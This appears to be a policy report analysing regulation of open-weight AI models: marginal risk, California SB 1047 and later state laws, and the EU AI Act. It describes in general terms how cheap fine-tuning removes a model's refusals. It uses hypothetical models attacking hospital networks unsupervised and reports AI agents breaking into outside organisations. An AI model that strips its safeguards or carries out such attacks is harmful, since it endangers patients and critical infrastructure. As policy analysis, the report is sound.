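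This doesn't settle whether to publish. The formal model also includes opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get and have almost no substitute, so publication gives them nearly the full benefit. Other terms cover how well defenders use the AI model, how many casual misusers the safeguards deter, and a one-time loss because nobody can recall the weights. If attackers were much better than defenders at using the AI model, publication could help attackers more, even though they find substitutes faster.

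At the starting values, the best policy was to give defenders the AI model 1.72 years before publication. That is close to the two-year maximum the analysis allowed, and Commey warns against treating it as a recommendation. A head start helps only if defenders use it. If they need two years on average to deploy protection and attackers need three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start has an 11% chance of getting protection in place first.

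Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31.3%, keeping the model closed in 18.3%, and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8%. These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. For example, keeping the model closed was best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. None of the inputs was measured, so the paper is more useful for identifying what a regulator should measure than for choosing a policy.

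In a simpler example with invented numbers, Heron's developer can publish now or wait, and a rival will publish an equally capable open-weight model in eight months. After that, everyone will have the capability either way, so the comparison covers only those eight months.

| Group | Extra months of access if Heron is published now | Effect of each month | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 2 | $6 million of harm | $12 million of harm |
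| Opportunistic attackers | 8 | $3 million of harm | $24 million of harm |
| Defenders | 5 | $5 million of harm prevented | $25 million of harm prevented |

The sophisticated attackers gain only two months from publication because they would find a substitute in that time without it. The defenders would need five months to find one, and the opportunists would have to wait for the rival model. Publishing now causes $36 million of harm and prevents $25 million, so waiting is better by $11 million.

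If the rival were only three months away, the advantage of waiting would shrink to $6 million. If it were eight months away but the sophisticated attackers already had a substitute, publishing now would be better by $1 million.

The result of that last case changes if there is also a 5% chance that further testing during the eight months would reveal a danger specific to Heron that would cause $400 million of harm if the weights were public. A developer that had waited could cancel the release. This possibility is worth $20 million, so waiting is again better, by $19 million.

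The example leaves out the ordinary benefits of publication to researchers and businesses, which would favour publishing. It also differs from Commey's model by giving the rival's release a fixed date. Commey assumes that each group finds substitutes independently, so no single event can supply everyone on the same day.

### Small risks that add up

In the example, Heron's developer takes the rival's release as given, and the rival can reason the same way about Heron. Each release then adds little risk beyond that of the models already available, but the total risk keeps growing. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by 5%, the total would rise by 63%.

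The *International AI Safety Report* has become more cautious about the test of added, or marginal, risk. The January 2025 edition reported a high-level consensus that governments and developers should judge openness by marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents the test as one approach, calls it complex in practice, and warns that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one. It also notes that some companies set their risk tolerance in marginal terms. Such a company could accept a more dangerous model simply because a competitor had already released one.

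Tse and colleagues face the same difficulty. They recommend the most intensive checks for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for models well below that level. As closed models improve, an ability that called for intensive checks may qualify for light ones a few years later, even though it is just as dangerous. To address this, they suggest that developers periodically review whether the accumulated growth in capability should change the threshold for release.

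A regulator could apply the test of added risk more strictly by comparing each release with two baselines. Comparing it with the models available on a fixed date, such as January 2024, would show how much the total risk had grown, and comparing it with those available today would show how much withholding it would help.

Supporters of the marginal test can reply that the baseline really is rising. If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute for Heron, withholding Heron doesn't take that substitute away, but it does keep Heron from defenders. This is a good argument for one developer deciding about one model, but a weaker one for a legislature, which can bind many developers at once and so should ask what would happen if none of them published. However, Congress can't bind a developer in Beijing, and NTIA accepted that restrictions would depend heavily on international agreement.

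### Evidence that arrives too late

NTIA conceded that the evidence needed to justify a restriction might appear only after a developer had released the model. It proposed watching closed models for dangerous abilities and making policy before open-weight models caught up. By July 2026 there was little time to do this. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, and the American government had taken nine months to get from the executive order to NTIA's report. A government that started studying a danger when it first appeared in a closed model could easily still be studying it when an open-weight model with the same ability came out, so the thresholds and legal powers would have to exist beforehand. If the first model with a dangerous ability is an open-weight one, watching closed models would give no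 warning.

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* puts more of the burden on developers, saying they should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, including malicious fine-tuning. NTIA's criteria, by contrast, favour publication when the evidence is uncertain, because they require strong evidence for a restriction and none for publication. The problem with this default is that publishing too early is harder to correct than waiting too long. A developer can't undo a release, but it can end a delay at any time, although defenders and researchers don't get the lost months back. This is a good reason to require a short delay for testing the most capable models, but a much weaker reason for an indefinite ban, because defenders and researchers lose more with every month it lasts.

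## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

A month after NTIA advised against restricting open weights, the California legislature passed a bill that could have stopped a developer from publishing some of them. Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against disasters such as biological attacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Since then California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a milder law. All three require large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but let them decide whether a model is safe to release.

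### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model also counted as a developer if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Heron, whose entire training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been too small to be covered.

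SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The definition also covered harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without a covered model, which is a narrow version of the marginal-risk test.

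Before training, the bill would have required the developer to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms. Before release, the developer would have had to run the tests, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill would have prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. From 2026, it would also have required a yearly independent audit.

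The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the breach caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later breach. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for the first breach and $30 million for a later one, not counting any damages.

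Under SB 1047, compute and cost determined which developers had to run tests, and capability determined whether they could release the model.

### The shutdown duty

An early version of SB 1047 included a shutdown requirement that no open-weight developer could have met. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI, described it in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* as a duty to halt the model and all its derivatives. The Alliance objected that a developer no longer controls the weights once a third party has downloaded them. Runway likewise could not control downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

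Wiener conceded this point. An intermediate amendment, quoted in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, limited the shutdown duty to machines in the custody, control or possession of the developer or of a company running a computing cluster. In the final text, a "full shutdown" meant stopping training and shutting down any copies and derivatives "controlled by a developer". Large cloud companies separately had to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, but someone running a downloaded copy would normally use far less.

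In August 2024 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in *Fortune* that programmers would hesitate to build on models that somebody else might delete. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill's shutdown duty didn't apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had read the bill the same way, and told the open-source community that its downloads would contain no "immutable kill switch". The final text supports this reading. The duty would therefore have done almost nothing about a published model, because the developer could switch off only its own copies.

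### Why publication could still be unlawful

Suppose Heron's developer trains a successor, Heron 2, with 2 × 10^26 FLOP at a cost of $150 million. Tests show that without its refusals, Heron 2 can break into hospital networks and disable them with no human help. If the developer keeps the model closed, it can argue that refusals, filters and account monitoring reduce the risk to a reasonable level, but it can't rely on any of these safeguards if it publishes the weights.

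SB 1047 required the developer's testing procedure to address changes made after training, and its definition of such changes expressly included removing safeguards. Its bar on release covered risks from derivatives as well as from the original model. The developer might therefore have been allowed to sell access to Heron 2 but not to publish its weights. Although the rule was written in terms of capability, it could have worked as a ban on open weights for a sufficiently dangerous model.

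Opponents focused on this effect. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, written about an earlier version, accepted that the bill wouldn't ban any existing open model but called it a gradual phasing out of open AI near the frontier. After the August amendments, the newsletter Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* still described the bill as "a kind of purgatory for open models". According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, start-ups opposed to the bill feared that companies such as Meta would close their models to reduce their liability, leaving firms that couldn't afford to train their own with nothing. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported the aim of responsible development but asked Wiener for changes to protect open source.

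Supporters thought the extra burden was justified. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024) described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source, but pointed to an open model that people were using on a massive scale to make child abuse imagery and that nobody could withdraw. He thought compliance would and should be demanding for open models much more advanced than those of 2024.

SB 1047 would have let a developer publish a very large model that posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm, so "ban" is too strong a word for the bill as a whole. The AI Alliance also acknowledged that no open model trained with 10^26 FLOP existed yet. But the opponents were right that an open model would not have had the same chance of meeting that standard as a closed model with the same abilities. Much would have depended on what a court considered unreasonable.

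The August amendments made that less frightening. They replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" with a duty of "reasonable care", as THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, and a developer can meet it even if a disaster follows. A court would have looked at how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of other developers with similarly powerful models. If most of those developers kept their models closed, the comparison could have counted against one that released its weights.

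### Liability for a stranger's changes

Li also objected that the bill would hold the original developer liable along with the person who misused the model, even though no developer can predict every use. Wiener answered, as reported in Transformer's *Wiener*, that developers would not be liable for the effects of a model that someone else had significantly fine-tuned.

Both descriptions were partly right, because each applied to different modifications. A stranger who crossed the fine-tuning threshold became the developer of a new covered model and took on a developer's duties, but one who stayed below it had no such duties. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* said that no agency could lower the $10 million floor and presented it as a permanent protection for the open-source community. The threshold applied to each person separately, and the overview relied on ordinary common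 law to stop groups from splitting the work to stay under it.

Removing Heron 2's refusals would cost a tiny fraction of $10 million. Even fine-tuning with the usual 1% of the original computation would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, one-fifteenth of the threshold. So the person who made the change most likely to make the model dangerous would have had no duties under the bill. If anyone had a duty of care about the result, it was the original developer, but that duty was to take precautions, and the developer would not automatically have been liable for whatever a stranger did.

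The final text also muddled the definition of a derivative, counting a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that excludes a copy whose refusals someone removed by cheap fine-tuning, although copies altered in other ways or combined with other software counted at any cost. The gap was probably a drafting mistake, since the same bill required developers to test for the removal of safeguards, but a defendant's lawyers would have used it.

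Two other provisions mattered to open-weight developers. The first would have required them to take reasonable care, as far as reasonably possible, to ensure that people could trace a derivative model's actions back to that model, which is difficult when a determined person can remove a watermark. The second would have voided contract terms that shifted liability to users in return for access, so developers could not have used their licences to pass on the risk.

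The bill's opponents proposed regulating conduct instead. The a16z interview *SB 1047*, with the investor Anjney Midha, ends its case against the bill by calling for regulation of high-risk applications and malicious users. The AI Alliance also wanted lawmakers to focus on how people used models. If lawmakers insisted on regulating developers, it asked them to limit the duties to what developers control.

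That limit is fair for anything that happens after the download, but less persuasive for the decision to publish, which the developer controls completely and makes only once. A duty to test and take care before publishing doesn't require the developer to foresee every use, and Heron 2's developer had already found the danger in its own tests.

### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill's trigger, based on cost and computation, would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. Regulating only the biggest models could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to basic functions. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their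 capabilities were developing, and didn't mention open weights or the shutdown duty.

The first objection is a good argument for a capability-based rule. A small model trained on the right biological data could be more dangerous than a huge one that writes advertisements. But SB 1047 used compute only as a first screen, then required the developer to assess what the model could do. Without a screen, somebody would have to test the small models too, and much of the cost would fall on the start-ups whose innovation Newsom wanted to protect.

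An earlier version of the bill had covered models that performed similarly to a 10^26 FLOP model. The AI Alliance complained that the benchmarks for this were undefined. It also objected to an exemption that depended on whether experts could bring out a "hazardous capability" by fine-tuning, because fine-tuning could add almost any capability. Legislators dropped both provisions, and Newsom then criticised the remaining bill for relying on size.

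The objection about deployment is an argument for regulating use rather than capability. That makes sense for a closed model that a hospital or a bank buys for a known purpose. But the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know who will use it or where, and someone who uses it for extortion won't register it as a high-risk deployment.

In his veto message, Newsom accepted that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe and might have to act alone. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that his administration had enlisted leading experts to help. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold. According to the bill's findings, smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Newsom's willingness to sign suggests that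 the weight of SB 1047's duties had mattered more to him than the threshold that triggered them.

### What the three states enacted

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The count includes the developer's own later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

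New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally combined the compute threshold with a training cost of $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An amendment replaced this test with California's definitions (New York State Senate, 2026), and the governor signed it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois General Assembly used the same trigger in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026.

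Under all three laws, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the results, and how it weighs them when deciding whether to release a model. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers must publish a much shorter report, on such things as the model's intended uses, and must also report critical safety incidents.

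The laws differ mainly in timing and enforcement:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration of large developers | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
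| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

These penalties apply only to large developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. This requirement revives a part of SB 1047. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including by following its own framework. The law doesn't require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe to publish.

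All three laws treat open-weight developers much like other developers, with no exemption and no extra duties. They define "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so uploading the weights counts as deployment, just as opening a paid service does. Once a developer publishes the weights, its framework no longer has to cover their security, because that duty applies only to *unreleased* weights.

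A developer of open weights would also find it harder to avoid a particular state. House Science Committee Democrats had warned Wiener that companies might not release models in California. New York's RAISE Act covers models that operate even partly in the state. The developer of a closed model can refuse customers there, but nobody can keep downloaded weights out.

In one respect the new laws are stricter than SB 1047. Like SB 1047, they exclude dangers from information that is already public, but only if it is available from a source other than foundation models, the general-purpose models these laws regulate. A developer therefore can't discount a danger on the grounds that a rival's model gives the same information, so new model releases don't raise the baseline for this kind of risk.

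### Heron 2 after publication

In mid-2028, with all three laws fully in force, Heron 2's developer, which has annual revenue of $2 billion, publishes the model's weights. A stranger removes the model's refusals and uploads the modified version. An extortionist runs this version unsupervised against hospital networks in all three states, and it does $1.2 billion of damage.

California requires the developer to have a framework, follow it and publish a transparency report before releasing a model. New York requires the same, and the developer must also have filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. Illinois adds its own registration, machine-readable risk summaries and the yearly audit. The developer must keep each audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, and that period has no obvious end for an open-weight model because nobody can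 recall the weights.

None of the three laws forbids the release, even though the developer's tests revealed the danger. The only obstacle is the developer's own framework. Publication breaks the law if the framework ruled out publishing a model with this ability, but it may be legal if the framework left the decision to management. A cautious legal department therefore has a reason to promise as little as possible in the framework.

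The developer probably has to report the attack, because publishing a model counts as deploying it, and the laws define catastrophic risk to include deployment that materially contributes to more than $1 billion of damage. A lawyer could argue that the stranger's version is somebody else's model, since each law covers incidents pertaining to the developer's own frontier models and none has a separate category for derivatives.

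California gives the developer 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Because the developer has no records from the stranger's copy, it may have to wait for investigators to link the software to Heron 2. If patients are still in imminent danger when the developer finds out, all three laws require it to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

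The new laws count a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the developer might not have had to report this attack if the extortionist had directed it step by step. SB 1047 would have covered an attack on critical infrastructure with or without that oversight.

If the developer fails to report in all three states, it faces at most $3 million in total penalties for a first violation. If it reports on time and has followed its framework, it pays nothing under these laws. Under SB 1047, publishing the model at all would probably have violated the bar on release, with a first penalty of up to $15 million and possibly damages.

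The stranger who modified the model has no duties under the California and New York laws, which apply only to someone who personally used more than 10^26 FLOP. Illinois's definition is worded more loosely, but the result is probably the same. The European rule on modifiers wouldn't cover the stranger either. The site that hosted the modified version also has no duties, because companies that only host or build on other people's models aren't frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains of the New York law.

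The hospitals could still sue the developer for negligence, because all three laws leave existing legal rights in place. New York's law expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible, and here the developer could blame the stranger and the extortionist. A court would have to decide whether the developer should have foreseen what they did. The hospitals' best evidence might be the transparency report, in which the developer had to summarise the risks it knew about when it published the weights.

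## The EU AI Act and its open-source exemption

The American state laws treat open-weight and closed models alike. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from some duties, unless they are capable enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". The Act therefore combines a release-based exemption with a capability-based limit.

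### The duties and the exemption

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose. It must have taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train, which is typical for a model with a billion parameters, and must produce language or turn text into images or video. A model that meets these criteria but can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, isn't general-purpose. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

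Under the Act, uploading a model's weights to a public site places the model on the market, just as opening a paid service does, provided the developer supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity". The model can be free of charge. The provider is the developer that uploads the model, not the site that hosts it, and its duties are the same whether it is based in Beijing, California or Paris.

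The European Commission sets out different duties for different kinds of model:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Model that qualifies as open source | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the regulator | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
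| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The Commission justifies the exemption by arguing that open models help research and economic growth, and that publishing the weights, architecture and instructions for use already provides a good deal of transparency. Weights reveal little about the training data, though, so developers must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the data. A researcher might learn from the summary which datasets to examine, but the duty to provide it doesn't require the developer to search them for abuse images, as Thiel did with LAION-5B.

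Neither justification for the exemption has much to do with how dangerous a model is. A model that can be used to attack hospitals is no safer because its documentation is public, which is a good reason to end the exemption for models with systemic risk. The exemption mostly reduces paperwork, and these rules don't require safety testing for ordinary closed models either.

### Which licences qualify

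A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it, including modified versions. The Commission says a licence fails if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids people to pass it on, or requires a further licence once a product exceeds a set number of users. Many open-weight licences contain such terms. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies that use these models, describes limits on commercial use and on volume. Models that the G7 ministers would call "Weights Available AI" will therefore often not qualify, even though anyone can download them.

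The exemption also requires free access to the model. A provider loses the exemption if it charges commercial users, offers the model only on its own website alongside paid advertisements, or collects users' personal data for anything other than the model's security. It may sell optional extras, such as technical support or a premium version, as long as the free model works without them.

The guidelines are less clear about safety restrictions. In one passage the Commission says a licence should restrict use only to ensure attribution and sharing on similar terms. A few paragraphs later it accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. It also lets developers verify users' identities before a download. A developer could apparently verify identities, forbid the model's use for hacking and still qualify for the exemption.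 But the licence must also allow redistribution, so the first approved user could lawfully repost the weights where nobody checks identities.

### How a model acquires systemic-risk status

The Act classes a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes this when training took more than 10^25 FLOP, as Heron's did. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. Officials could therefore learn of an open-weight model months before the first download, but the Act doesn't require the provider to get their approval before publishing it.

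A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the class despite the compute, for instance because it scores poorly on benchmarks. The provider has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, so Heron would stay in the class even if it reliably refused to help with attacks. That is the right approach for open weights, since someone who downloads them can remove the refusals.

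The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It may need this power for distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of another model, because its method of counting compute leaves out the compute used to train the model that produced those outputs. The method does include fine-tuning, the generation of private training data and the training of any weights merged into the model.

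Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to generate answers from Heron and 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train a smaller model on them. The total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, although training Heron took 3 × 10^25. The smaller model might gain much of Heron's ability to break into business software. The presumption wouldn't apply to it, so officials would probably have to discover the danger themselves and designate the model.

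The Commission also says the ability required for the class will rise as the best models improve. In 2028 a developer could argue that its new model was no longer among the most advanced, even if it could do everything that had made Heron dangerous in 2026. The marginal-risk test has the same weakness. A fixed capability threshold, such as the ability to attack a hospital network unaided, wouldn't rise as models improve.

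### Duties that continue after publication

The Commission treats a model as a single model from the start of its main training run until people stop using it, and expects the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout that period. A provider that publishes the weights loses most of its means of doing so.

A provider can test an open-weight model before releasing it. The Act requires adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. For an open-weight model, a serious test would include removing its refusals, and the Commission's guidelines offer some support for this. The Commission argues that a provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification by someone else will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones, and removing refusals is one of the most predictable modifications.

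Continuing to reduce the risk is harder. If someone discovers six months after release that Heron can disable hospital equipment, the developer can do little beyond publishing a safer version and a warning.

A developer can report only the incidents it learns about. The Commission counts an incident as serious if the model directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including deaths and severe disruption of critical infrastructure. Heron's developer would probably learn of an attack from the police, a security company or the news. It could set up a public address for reports and watch the hosting sites for modified versions, but it would miss any attack that investigators never traced to Heron. The guidelines also don't settle whether the developer must report an attack that used a stranger's modified version, such as Heron-Free.

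The cybersecurity duty is partly meant to prevent theft of the weights, so much of it loses its purpose once the developer publishes them. The duty still matters before publication, especially during a staged release. If thieves took Heron's weights while only vetted partners had access, the developer would lose its chance to cancel the release.

Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in final form in July 2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code acknowledges that monitoring misuse of open-weight models after release is difficult, and encourages their developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the models. These priorities are sensible because developers control all three.

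A provider that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties but must show another way that it meets them, and it can expect more questions from the regulator. Among developers of open-weight models, Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, while Özcan and colleagues cite a report that the French company Mistral had committed to the Code.

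### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act recognises that fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but doesn't say when whoever does it becomes a provider. The Commission's general rule is that a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third compute test, under which the programmer behind Heron-Free did not count as a provider, is only an "indicative criterion" for such a change.

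The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one, so a fixed threshold would have made it easier to become a provider by modifying a large model. The Commission also wanted to protect the many European businesses that adapt models rather than build their own. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that companies making small changes "should not be unduly burdened". The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

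Suppose Egret, another hypothetical open-weight model, has 500 billion parameters and took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word), so Egret's developer must have trained it on about 17 trillion tokens.

Someone now removes Egret's refusals by training it on 10,000 examples of compliant answers, each 1,000 tokens long. That makes 10 million tokens, and the compute is:

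6 × (5 × 10^11 parameters) × (10^7 tokens) = 3 × 10^19 FLOP

| Training | FLOP | Share of Egret's original compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 5 × 10^25 | 100% |
| Threshold for becoming a provider | 1.67 × 10^25 | 33% |
| Fine-tuning at the usual 1% | 5 × 10^23 | 1% |
| Removing the refusals | 3 × 10^19 | 0.00006% |

The modifier would have to use about 560,000 times as much compute to reach the threshold. Removing refusals takes little compute because Egret learned how to attack computers during its original training, and the new examples only teach it to answer when someone asks. Compute measures the amount of training, which is a poor guide to how much more dangerous the model became.

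The test can also apply to people who have done nothing risky. A company that trained Egret on another 6 trillion tokens of Finnish literature and public records would use about 36% of the original compute, so it would become a provider. For an ordinary model, its duties would cover only the modification, such as documenting the new data. But Egret is a systemic-risk model, so the company would have to notify the Commission and take on the full duties for testing, risk reduction and incident reporting.

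If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original training took and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold for models with systemic risk at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24. That is a fifth of the normal threshold for Egret. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify Egret would be a provider if it couldn't estimate Egret's training compute, but not if Egret's developer had published the figure. The person who removed the refusals would be far below either threshold.

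Removing Egret's refusals might still fall within the Commission's general principle, since it could significantly change the model's systemic risk. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, so a determined regulator could perhaps treat the modifier as a provider regardless of how much compute the modification used. The Commission's published answers make this unlikely, because they say that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and specify the one-third test. A hobbyist with no commercial activity might also fall outside the Act.

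### Options for regulating modifiers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three approaches: directly regulating developers who modify models, making the original developers deal with the risk, and relying on guidance and existing law.

Regulating modifiers directly would let officials act against the person who made a dangerous change. Even a light duty to register would tell officials who was modifying powerful models and why. But there are many modifiers, from students to multinationals. During 2023, the number of organisations using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which allows modification, grew from about 1,000 to more than 18,000. Small companies would find the rules most expensive, and some would ignore them if they thought a regulator was unlikely to notice. Modifiers may also know too little about the original model to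 judge what they have changed, although those who hold the weights can test more thoroughly than those who fine-tune through a service.

If the duties fell on original developers, the law would cover far fewer companies, most of them with more money and expertise. It could make them screen customers, monitor or limit fine-tuning, test how modifications affect the risk, and warn modifiers about dangerous changes. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many such duties would be impractical for open models. A developer that publishes weights can still test a version without refusals, leave a safety margin for later improvements and issue warnings, but it can't screen or stop the people who download them. This approach could also leave officials with no power over the modifier. A company might exploit that by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do.

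The third option is to issue voluntary guidance and let the courts apply tort law, under which people can sue for harm caused by carelessness. Courts can deal with dangers that no legislator predicted, and modifiers pay only if harm occurs. But a hospital that was harmed would have to prove that a developer's carelessness caused the damage, even though the developer would hold most of the evidence. Guidance could help by giving judges a standard of reasonable care, but it would do little about the person who made Heron-Free if nobody could identify them.

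Williams and colleagues would start with guidance and duties on original developers, then regulate some modifiers if the harm from modified models justified it. They would replace a test based only on compute with three questions:

1. Does the law already regulate the original model?
2. Did the modifier knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards?
3. If not, did the modifier have another reason to think the risk might have become unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer, a large gain in ability at dangerous tasks, or heavy use of compute?

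If the answer to the first question and to either of the others was yes, the modifier would have to register and then show either that the change hadn't raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that other measures, such as keeping the model in a restricted environment, had dealt with the risk.

This test would cover the person who removed Egret's refusals with 3 × 10^19 FLOP. It would probably not cover the Finnish project, unless the project's heavy use of compute counted against it. It would also exempt anyone who weakened the safeguards by accident and had no reason to suspect they had done so. It identifies who has increased the danger much better than the Commission's test does.

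Enforcement would be harder because a regulator can roughly estimate compute from the size of a model and its new training data, but proving "knowingly" requires evidence of what a person knew. Registration would mostly reach modifiers willing to identify themselves, including many security testers and novelists with lawful reasons for removing refusals. Hosts could make evasion harder by asking for proof of registration before accepting a modified systemic-risk model, but anyone could still share the files elsewhere. The original developer would therefore still need to test for this modification before publishing.

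### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce providers' duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order providers to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025, including many older open-weight models, have until August 2027 to comply.

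The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their duties. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients when she announced the requests to the news site Euractiv, so developers of open-weight models may be among them.

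The publicly known cases concern closed models. In October Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents had broken into outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to those incidents. An open-weight developer asked about monitoring could describe only use on its own service and what it had learned from others.

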